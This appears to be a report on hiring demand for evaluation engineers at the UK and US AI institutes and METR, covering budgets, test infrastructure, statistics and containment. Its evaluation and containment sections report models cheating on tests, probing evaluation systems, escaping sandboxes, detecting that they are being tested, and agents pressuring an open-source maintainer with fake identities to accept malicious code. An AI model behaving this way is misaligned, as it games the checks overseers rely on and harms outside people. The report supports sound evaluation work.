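# Demand for evaluation engineers at AI safety institutes and third-party evaluators

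## Who tests AI models from outside the companies, and whom do they employ?

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and since 2023 government institutes and a few independent nonprofits have run them too. These outside organisations need engineers who can build the tests, get a model to show its full ability and interpret the scores. The three most relevant to this report are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government centre long known as CAISI, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

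AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sorts the properties worth testing into four groups. Evaluators look for abilities that would help someone misuse a model, for instance to attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon. They look for harm to society, such as manipulation or bias. They try to break the model's safeguards. They also check for anything that could lead to a loss of human control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

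In the same paper, DSIT argues for testing outside the companies. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. DSIT wanted tests free of commercial pressure. It also said that tests related to national security can require very sensitive knowledge that only a government has. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told The New York Times in 2026 that companies cannot "mark their own homework".

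AI companies have their own reasons to let outsiders test their models. AISI has a red team, a group that attacks a model the way a hostile user would, and in the spring of 2026 it took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips. The team reports such flaws to the developer, which tries to fix them. An outsider's verdict should also persuade the public more readily than the developer's own. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, leading developers agreed with the White House to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The agreement is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the companies can limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them at all.

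### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

A quiz is easy to mark with a short program that sends the model each question, compares the reply with an answer key and adds up the score. Much of the testing that now matters concerns agents, AI models that take many steps by themselves using tools such as a command line or a browser. To test an agent, an engineer has to supply a task with a starting state and a scoring rule, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The engineer also has to build a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run code without reaching real systems.

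One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. If an agent completed 25 steps and then got stuck, a pass-or-fail score would not show how close it came to finishing.

The final result can also hide an agent's mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Checking only the booking might miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Evaluators therefore read the record of what the agent did. IFP, a Washington think tank, says they read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. Some models also cheat. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR found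 that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly got at hidden information that helped it through difficult evaluations. A badly built test can now do damage outside the laboratory as well as give a wrong result. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The UK institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team, and Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security". Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

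The institute is legally just a part of its department, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a DSIT directorate. Its founding paper ruled out any role as a regulator. AISI does not certify models as safe or take responsibility for companies' decisions to release them. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers would give it statutory powers, the reply began with the government's view that existing regulators are best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

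AISI has no legal powers, so it depends on what companies choose to share. They have shared a good deal, though not how they train their leading models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

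The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its *About* page that it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, whereas The New York Times put its total staff at roughly 100. The institute is better placed to know its own headcount. Not all of its technical staff build tests, since the institute also researches how chatbots sway political opinions and new methods of controlling AI systems.

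### The US centre

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and by the end of that month the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nearly everything written about it uses the name CAISI.

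CAISI's mandate is broader than AISI's in some ways and narrower in others. NIST's CAISI page describes the center as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, particularly Chinese ones, for their abilities, security flaws and any hidden "backdoors". Its mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome" regulation by other governments, a task that does not appear in AISI's founding paper.

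CAISI has no statutory basis. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* and *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, both criticise this. No company or other agency has to act on the centre's findings. The law also doesn't set its duties, which is one reason successive officials could rename and redirect it so easily. On paper it answers to NIST's director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November 2026, with no permanent head in place, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

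NIST publishes no headcount for CAISI. Transformer reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI has 100 people, CAISI has at most about 33, and that limit rises if AISI has more. The same article noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with their newest models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, though any findings it shared privately may not have appeared in those documents.

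### METR and the other evaluators

Third-party evaluators such as METR are organizations outside government that test models they did not develop. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 as the evaluations team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR announced its independence in September 2023. It studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and it is best known for measuring the length of tasks that agents can finish alone, based on how long those tasks take humans.

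METR has no official mandate, so it has to negotiate access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's conclusions, but it may ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. Other outside evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs its permission to publish them.

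METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy team. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but the companies give it free use of their models, which is valuable because it runs agents constantly. Government and independent testing overlap more than their formal structures would suggest, since the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice and AISI is both a partner and a funder.

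Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and so has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to AISI.

### What the budget figures cover

Published budgets for these organisations seem to contradict one another, mostly because they cover different periods.

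| Body | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | Financial year 2025/26 |
| AISI | £60 million a year | Plan for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| AISI | £240 million | Total of those four years |
| AISI | £360 million | Period not stated; press figure from spring 2026 |
| AISI | £120 million | Extra money announced in October 2026; period not stated |
| CAISI | $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
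| CAISI | $15 million | The appropriation plus one year's half of a $10 million loan |
| CAISI | $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 |
| METR | About $17 million | One philanthropic award, October 2024 |
| METR | About $8.2 million | Annual operating budget reported in 2025 |

The yearly sums for AISI and the four-year total come from DSIT (2025), which published its research budgets that October and described the money as enough to maintain current operations. The plan was a small cut in cash terms and a larger one after inflation. The figures are easy to misread, and a September 2026 column in Mint presented the £240 million that AISI "got" in 2025 as if it were extra money on top of an annual budget of £66 million.

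The New York Times gave the £360 million figure without dates. Adding 2025/26 to the four planned years makes only £306 million, so the newspaper may have included spending from before April 2025. It cannot have counted the additional £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced about five months later. The Treasury gave no timetable for that money, but if ministers spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

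IFP explains the gap between the two current figures for CAISI's funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, and a federal modernisation fund lent another $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million. Since the loan covered only those two years, the Associated Press had good reason to return to the $10 million figure in November. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, records the request for $27 million and 34 new posts for AI work at NIST. If CAISI has only about 30 people, that many posts could double its staff. IFP thinks even this is too little and estimates that everything the government has asked of CAISI would cost at least $84 million a year.

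AISI's budget is almost six to eight times CAISI's, depending on which figures are compared. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's appropriation, which matches the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI has one-eighth of its counterpart's budget. Comparing £66 million with $15 million instead gives Transformer's figure of "almost six times."

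METR's finances are less clear. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), by METR, announced the award, which came through a funding initiative and was not a yearly budget. The $8.2 million figure comes from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry on a nonprofit-data site. It is probably too low by now, because METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new researchers, operations staff and policy staff, as well as contractors who became full-time employees.

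### The evaluation engineer

An evaluation engineer builds, runs or analyses tests of AI models. In a small team, one person may do all three.

Building the test infrastructure means writing the tasks, scaffolds, sandboxes and scoring programs, and getting them to run reliably at scale. AISI's staff created Inspect, open-source software for writing and running evaluations, which other evaluators also use. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. A model that fails with a poor scaffold may succeed with a good one, so a low score can result from poor elicitation as easily as from a lack of ability. Evaluators also need statistical analysis, because an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. They have to decide how many attempts are enough, whether a gap between two models is more than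 luck, and whether the test measures what it is supposed to.

Hardly any employers advertise for an "evaluation engineer". METR calls everyone who does this work technical staff. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page lists software engineers, research engineers and scientists, while the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Careers* page lists researchers and engineers. The same teams include biologists, security specialists and measurement experts, so the headcounts of AISI, CAISI and METR are only upper limits on how many evaluation engineers each employs.

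## What does an evaluation engineer have to be able to do?

An agent evaluation starts with a question, such as whether a new model could break into a computer system without human help, and ends with a score and an estimate of how reliable that score is. The work draws on software engineering, elicitation and statistics. For example, one standard test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a simulated machine to find a hidden string of characters, the flag.

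### From a task to a score

The engineer first writes the task, which consists of the instructions the agent will read, the files and programs it starts with, and a scoring rule. Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge is simple, because a short program can compare the agent's answer with the flag. Designing a realistic weakness is harder and takes someone who knows how attackers work. A common failure is a task that no one can solve as written. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking challenge that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert. Without the alert, AISI might have counted the run as evidence that the model lacked the skill.

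The agent will run code, so it needs a sandbox. For a small challenge this is often a container, a sealed-off package of files and programs that shares a computer with many others. A simulated company network, which evaluators call a cyber range, takes several connected virtual machines. Building either one requires systems administration skills and a good deal of security knowledge. If the engineer forgets to install a program that the task assumes, the agent fails because of the setup rather than a lack of ability. A sandbox can also reveal information about the people running the test. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.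 An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

A scaffold then connects the model to the sandbox. In its simplest form, it sends the model the instructions, runs whatever command the model writes in reply, returns the output, and repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of budget. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit's engineers try a new model on a small development set of tasks, pick a suitable scaffold and fix any failures that have nothing to do with ability. A model might, for instance, write its commands in a format the scaffold does not recognise, and score zero on tasks it could do. METR keeps the tasks for the real test separate, since tuning the scaffold on those would inflate the model's score. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, METR also has to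 find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private test tasks.

Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, has a separate component for each of these jobs. A dataset holds the tasks, a solver holds the scaffold, a scorer marks the outcome, and a sandbox setting determines where the agent's commands run. A biologist can therefore write tasks while a software engineer improves the scaffold, and an evaluator can test a second model on the same tasks by changing one line. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and only its commands enter the sandbox. According to AISI's *Software Engineer* advert, recruits might extend the plugins that provide these sandboxes, add support for a new open-weight model, or fix Inspect when a developer's software changes in the middle of a test. METR also uses Inspect, through its own cloud software, Hawk.

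One attempt at a task proves little, so evaluators have the model make many. METR runs a model on each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory these take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and METR has to restart some runs.

Running many agents at once is a separate specialism. In March, METR (2026) advertised for a cloud engineer to look after "many thousands of concurrent running containers" and asked for at least eight years' experience. At that scale, an engineer uses software such as Kubernetes to spread the containers over many machines, and has to decide how much memory each container gets, which networks it can reach and who may control it. Rare faults also occur regularly when there are so many runs. If 1% of runs hit a fault, then 1,000 runs will include about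 ten that look like failures by the model until somebody checks the logs. Long tasks have more time to hit a fault, so these errors can make a model look worse on long tasks, which matter most.

After the runs, an evaluation engineer has to analyse the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. In the case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff analysed 6,390 transcripts and found quality problems such as refusals, where the model declines to do the task, and faults in the tools. Neither problem shows that the model lacks the ability to do the task.

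Cheating distorts scores in the opposite direction. AISI counts as cheating any shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the evaluation software until it leaks the flag. Every model AISI checked cheated in some hacking tests, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs, and people review transcripts by hand. It thinks its published results contain no undetected cheating, but warns that these methods may work less well on more capable models.

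The engineer can only then finalise the scores, analyse them and write the report. The report has to give the scaffold, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the uncertainty, since readers who see only a percentage cannot tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a weak test. Writing it also takes some diplomacy. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR published it in June. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

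### Why a weak setup understates a model

An evaluator may miss a dangerous ability by putting less effort into elicitation than a determined attacker would. The clearest recent evidence concerns computing budgets. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes) that an agent may use in one attempt.

In work published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular, another evaluator, raised those caps well above the usual level. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. For the agents to use the extra budget, AISI had to give them a tool that compresses the earlier part of the record, because a model can keep only a limited amount of text in view. AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's,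 but newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold cannot explain the whole gain.

AISI's mid-2026 follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, found larger effects. It estimated that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled human roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. AISI had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that this task length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress, so an evaluator who sets too small a token budget could report a level of risk that is about a year out of date. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, the 20-hour test described earlier, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

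An evaluation engineer has to raise a model's token budget until the score stops rising, separately for each kind of task, because extra computing power helps more on some tasks than others. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

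A single run is fairly cheap even with a large token budget, but a whole evaluation is expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same absolute gain, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the last. A very large budget can also reveal an ability that few attackers could afford to use. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50, which is a better indication of the practical threat than the 20% success rate.

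### How far to trust a score

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If the tasks are independent of one another, it is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±9.6 points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

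A rival solves 66 of the 100 tasks. Its score has a standard error of 4.7 points, which combines with the first model's 4.9 to give a standard error of √(4.9² + 4.7²), or 6.8 points, for the gap between them. The 95% interval for the gap is 6 ± 13 points. The rival could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 19 points better, so an evaluator could not honestly rank the two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, an evaluator would need about 1,000 independent tasks for each model. Giving both models the same tasks reduces that number, because some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. But if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the gap on 100 shared tasks would still be about ±9 points.

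The calculation gets worse when tasks resemble one another. Writing 100 unrelated tasks is slow, so engineers often write several versions of each idea, and a model that knows the trick tends to solve all of them. Take 20 families of five tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family. The variance then grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3, from 4.9 to 8.5 points, and the interval widens to about ±17 points. The 100 tasks provide only as much information as 33 independent ones. METR faces this problem in practice. Its suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

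Repeating each task makes an agent's measured success rate more precise, but only to a limited extent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts add information only about the mixed third. If the agent solves those half the time, going from one attempt to six on 100 independent tasks cuts the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.2 points and takes six times as much computing. Adding new tasks would usually be a better use of money, but people need time to write them.

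AISI has built software for both problems. HiBayES, which AISI introduced in 2025, fits a hierarchical model, which estimates differences between task families and between tasks within a family at the same time. A newer tool, optstop, keeps running tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. The engineer still has to decide which tasks belong together and whether the set represents the ability being tested.

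### The time horizon, and why it is getting harder to measure

A percentage score depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced it, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes.

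To find the human times, METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the successful attempts. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. People often misread the horizon as the length of time an agent can work alone. It measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

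The curve looks more precise than the data allow. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more certain than any single model's figure, although the reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

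Very capable models are also harder to measure, because the curve can only locate the point where an agent starts to fail if the suite includes tasks that the agent fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Adding harder tasks is expensive because every human attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days.

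Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon almost impossible to estimate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual rule, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A scoring decision that seems minor changed the estimate more than twentyfold, and it depended on people reading transcripts correctly.

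By November METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can check whether code works, but people have to assess less clear-cut work, such as choosing a good research direction. Nobody yet knows how far progress in coding carries over to such work.

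One of METR's tasks of that kind asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the proposals and did not consider any of them useful, Newsroom America reported. For now, AI can do much of the coding in an evaluation, but METR still needs people to decide what is worth testing.

### Containment

Evaluation engineers have to balance elicitation, which means giving an agent every tool and freedom a real attacker would have, against containment, which means taking some of those freedoms away. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken actions against real people and organisations on the live internet after it got this balance wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 attempts. Agents took such actions in ten of these runs. AISI counted 19 actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by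 GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer spotted the code and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The agent reached the project without breaking out of its sandbox, because AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common practice among evaluators.

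Several causes were ordinary engineering faults. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Most importantly, the evaluation had no live monitoring. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then shut everything down within an hour.

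Some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts do not explain all of it. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits. In AISI's September simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks more often than the company's earlier models, so the problem is not confined to one developer.

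AISI's remedies all create work for engineers. It is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges so that an agent can reach little beyond what the task requires. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Staff now have to justify internet access each time they grant it. All of this requires knowledge of network security that a machine-learning researcher may never have needed.

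### What the job advertisements ask for

Employers advertise much the same work but divide it up differently. AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* post is 60% designing and building evaluations, 30% infrastructure and 10% research and communication. AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice for its cyber team adds testing models before release and investigating behaviour such as cheating. CAISI advertised for one person, working alone or leading a team, to develop evaluations, run machine-learning experiments, maintain the software and brief officials. METR has a separate cloud specialist, and its mid-2026 advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* covers the staff who run evaluations. The table combines these duties with those in AISI's software post and the team descriptions on CAISI's careers page.

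| Part of the work | AISI | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring | Design cyber ranges and challenges; improve scoring methods | Develop or adapt evaluations; measure partial progress on hard tasks | Make evaluations faster and more informative |
| Sandboxes and scale | Extend Inspect's sandboxes; keep test environments robust | Build infrastructure for large, quick evaluations | Run thousands of containers; control networks and access |
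| Scaffolds and elicitation | Build scaffolds with hacking tools; improve agents' performance | Evaluate agents; run machine-learning experiments | Fit new models into scaffolds |
| Transcripts | Investigate novel behaviour, including cheating | Assess agents that game their scoring | Spot bugs in transcripts |
| Analysis and reporting | Design metrics; interpret results; write papers | Check statistical validity; brief officials | Choose analyses and graphs; write for developers and regulators |

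The required experience is narrower than the list of duties. For its cybersecurity post, AISI requires Python, the usual programming language for this work, and a background in at least one kind of security testing. A suitable candidate might have spent only a year or so as a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to attack their systems. For its software post, AISI selects mainly for communication and the ability to write good code quickly. METR wants strong engineers who work fast and notice small details, and treats research judgement as a bonus. For the lower of its two grades, CAISI requires a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering and does not accept a degree instead.

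None of these advertisements lists statistics as a requirement, though every job involves producing or interpreting scores. The institutes partly make up for this by hiring specialists. AISI has a Science of Evaluation team, which ran the computing-budget study. At CAISI, NIST assigns the Applied Systems team to check whether benchmarks are statistically valid, and a different team builds the infrastructure for large evaluations.

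Few people probably combine all three skills, though nobody seems to have counted, because each skill comes from a different career. A cloud engineer learns to keep commercial systems running and rarely has to draw conclusions from results on only 33 tasks, while a statistician may never have managed a container. Elicitation is the hardest skill to learn from outside the field because it takes practice with the newest models and large computing budgets, which are mostly found at AI companies and a handful of evaluators. Elicitation skills also go out of date quickly. Until late 2025, giving an agent a much larger computing budget seldom changed the result, so an engineer who learned the job then would have become used to running tests with small budgets, which now produce misleading scores.

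A team can divide the work among specialists, but each specialist needs to understand much of what the others do. A crashed container, an unsuitable scaffold and a real lack of ability in the model can all look like the same failed run in the results, and someone has to know enough about all three to tell which one caused it.

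## How strong is the demand, and how can it be measured?

Demand for evaluation engineers can mean that AI needs more testing, that employers have money for more posts, or that employers cannot fill the posts they have. Any of these can be true without the others. Congress gave CAISI less than an eighth of the money that IFP thinks its work requires, so most of that need never became jobs. An employer with plenty of money may advertise dozens of posts and fill each one within weeks. Only posts that stay empty despite a serious search suggest a shortage of people, and even then the employer may be paying too little or taking too long to hire.

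| Evidence | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that nobody runs, or that come too late | A need for more testing | Partial counts of who tests new models |
| Job adverts and staffing budgets | Funded vacancies | Job boards, budgets and a three-year count of adverts |
| Time taken to fill a post | Unfilled vacancies | Apparently nothing from AISI, CAISI or METR |
| Offers that candidates decline | Unfilled vacancies, and perhaps the reason | Apparently nothing from AISI, CAISI or METR |
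| Rising pay | Employers competing for too few people | Salaries in adverts |
| Employers' own statements | Any of these, depending on the wording | Several, the clearest from METR |

Pay is a better signal of demand at a nonprofit than in government. METR can raise its offers when it struggles to hire, and by September 2026 it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. AISI and CAISI must follow government pay rules, so their salaries could stay flat however badly they needed people.

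### Why evaluators need to run more tests

Outsiders still run a minority of the tests that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies which organisations ran 519 evaluations reported in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their new models. Developers ran 68% themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. Many of the outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards. The count excludes confidential evaluations, which probably include much of AISI's work. It also doesn't establish how many outside tests would be enough.

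Developers sometimes bring in outsiders because their own staff are too busy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, lists extra capacity during intensive testing as one use of outside assessors, along with specialist knowledge. This makes an evaluator's workload uneven. A company knows when its next model is due and can plan for it, but an outside evaluator that works with several companies may have to test several models at once. It cannot easily recruit for a rush of a few weeks, because a new engineer would take too long to learn the job.

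Each model also needs more kinds of tests than it used to. In its advert for evaluation staff, METR describes a three-month risk assessment covering several companies, with many evaluations running at once. Its staff measured what the models could do and collected evidence on how they tend to behave and how easily people can monitor what they are doing. METR expects to do much more of this work.

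Longer tasks also add to the workload. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model could finish tasks that take a person three hours. Six months later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could finish 12-hour tasks, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Narrowing that interval would require harder tasks.

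If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 20 new tasks, three-hour tasks would take 180 hours of work, or four and a half working weeks, and 24-hour tasks would take 1,440 hours, or 36 weeks. The professionals who attempt the tasks would account for most of that time, but engineers have to build the tasks, keep the environments running and find the faults that only appear after many hours. Lee also points out that real jobs involve other people and that the goals of a job can change halfway through. Simulating a colleague who changes the instructions is harder than supplying a folder of files and an answer key.

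### How much testing does the law require?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can do much of this themselves, but those that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for the most serious risks. They can skip the outside tests if a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified.

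Because of that last exception, a shortage of evaluators would directly reduce independent testing in Europe. A developer could look for an evaluator, find none available, and release its model without breaking the code, although it would have to allow for the added uncertainty when judging the risk. How often developers use the exception would be among the best available measures of unmet demand, but it could mislead, since a developer could set terms that no good evaluator would accept. METR, probably the best-known candidate for such work, says it cannot yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal regulatory role would need.

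American state law has created less work for outside evaluators so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they involve third parties. It does not require them to commission outside tests, so a developer can comply by disclosing that it used hardly any third parties. Having to disclose this may embarrass some companies into commissioning tests.

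Congress could also remove some of the state requirements. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* described a federal bill that would block state laws on transparency, third-party auditing, independent verification and incident reporting. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would presumably want test results before giving such an order, and CAISI is the department's testing centre. The bill could therefore reduce demand for auditors under state law while increasing demand for government evaluators. Critics noted that it would block the state laws before the federal system was ready, which might leave a period with neither in effect.

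Enforcing the European rules also takes technical staff. The European AI Office can evaluate models itself, and in March 2024 it advertised for technology specialists on contracts in function group IV, the highest of four bands for EU contract staff. Recruits normally need a university degree and EU citizenship. Their pay follows a common EU scale, so managers cannot raise it to match an AI company's offer. The citizenship rule excludes British and American engineers without an EU passport, even those who have learned the job at AISI, Apollo Research or METR. AI safety employers surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) said that European citizens who already know the field were among the hardest people to find.

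### Counting the vacancies

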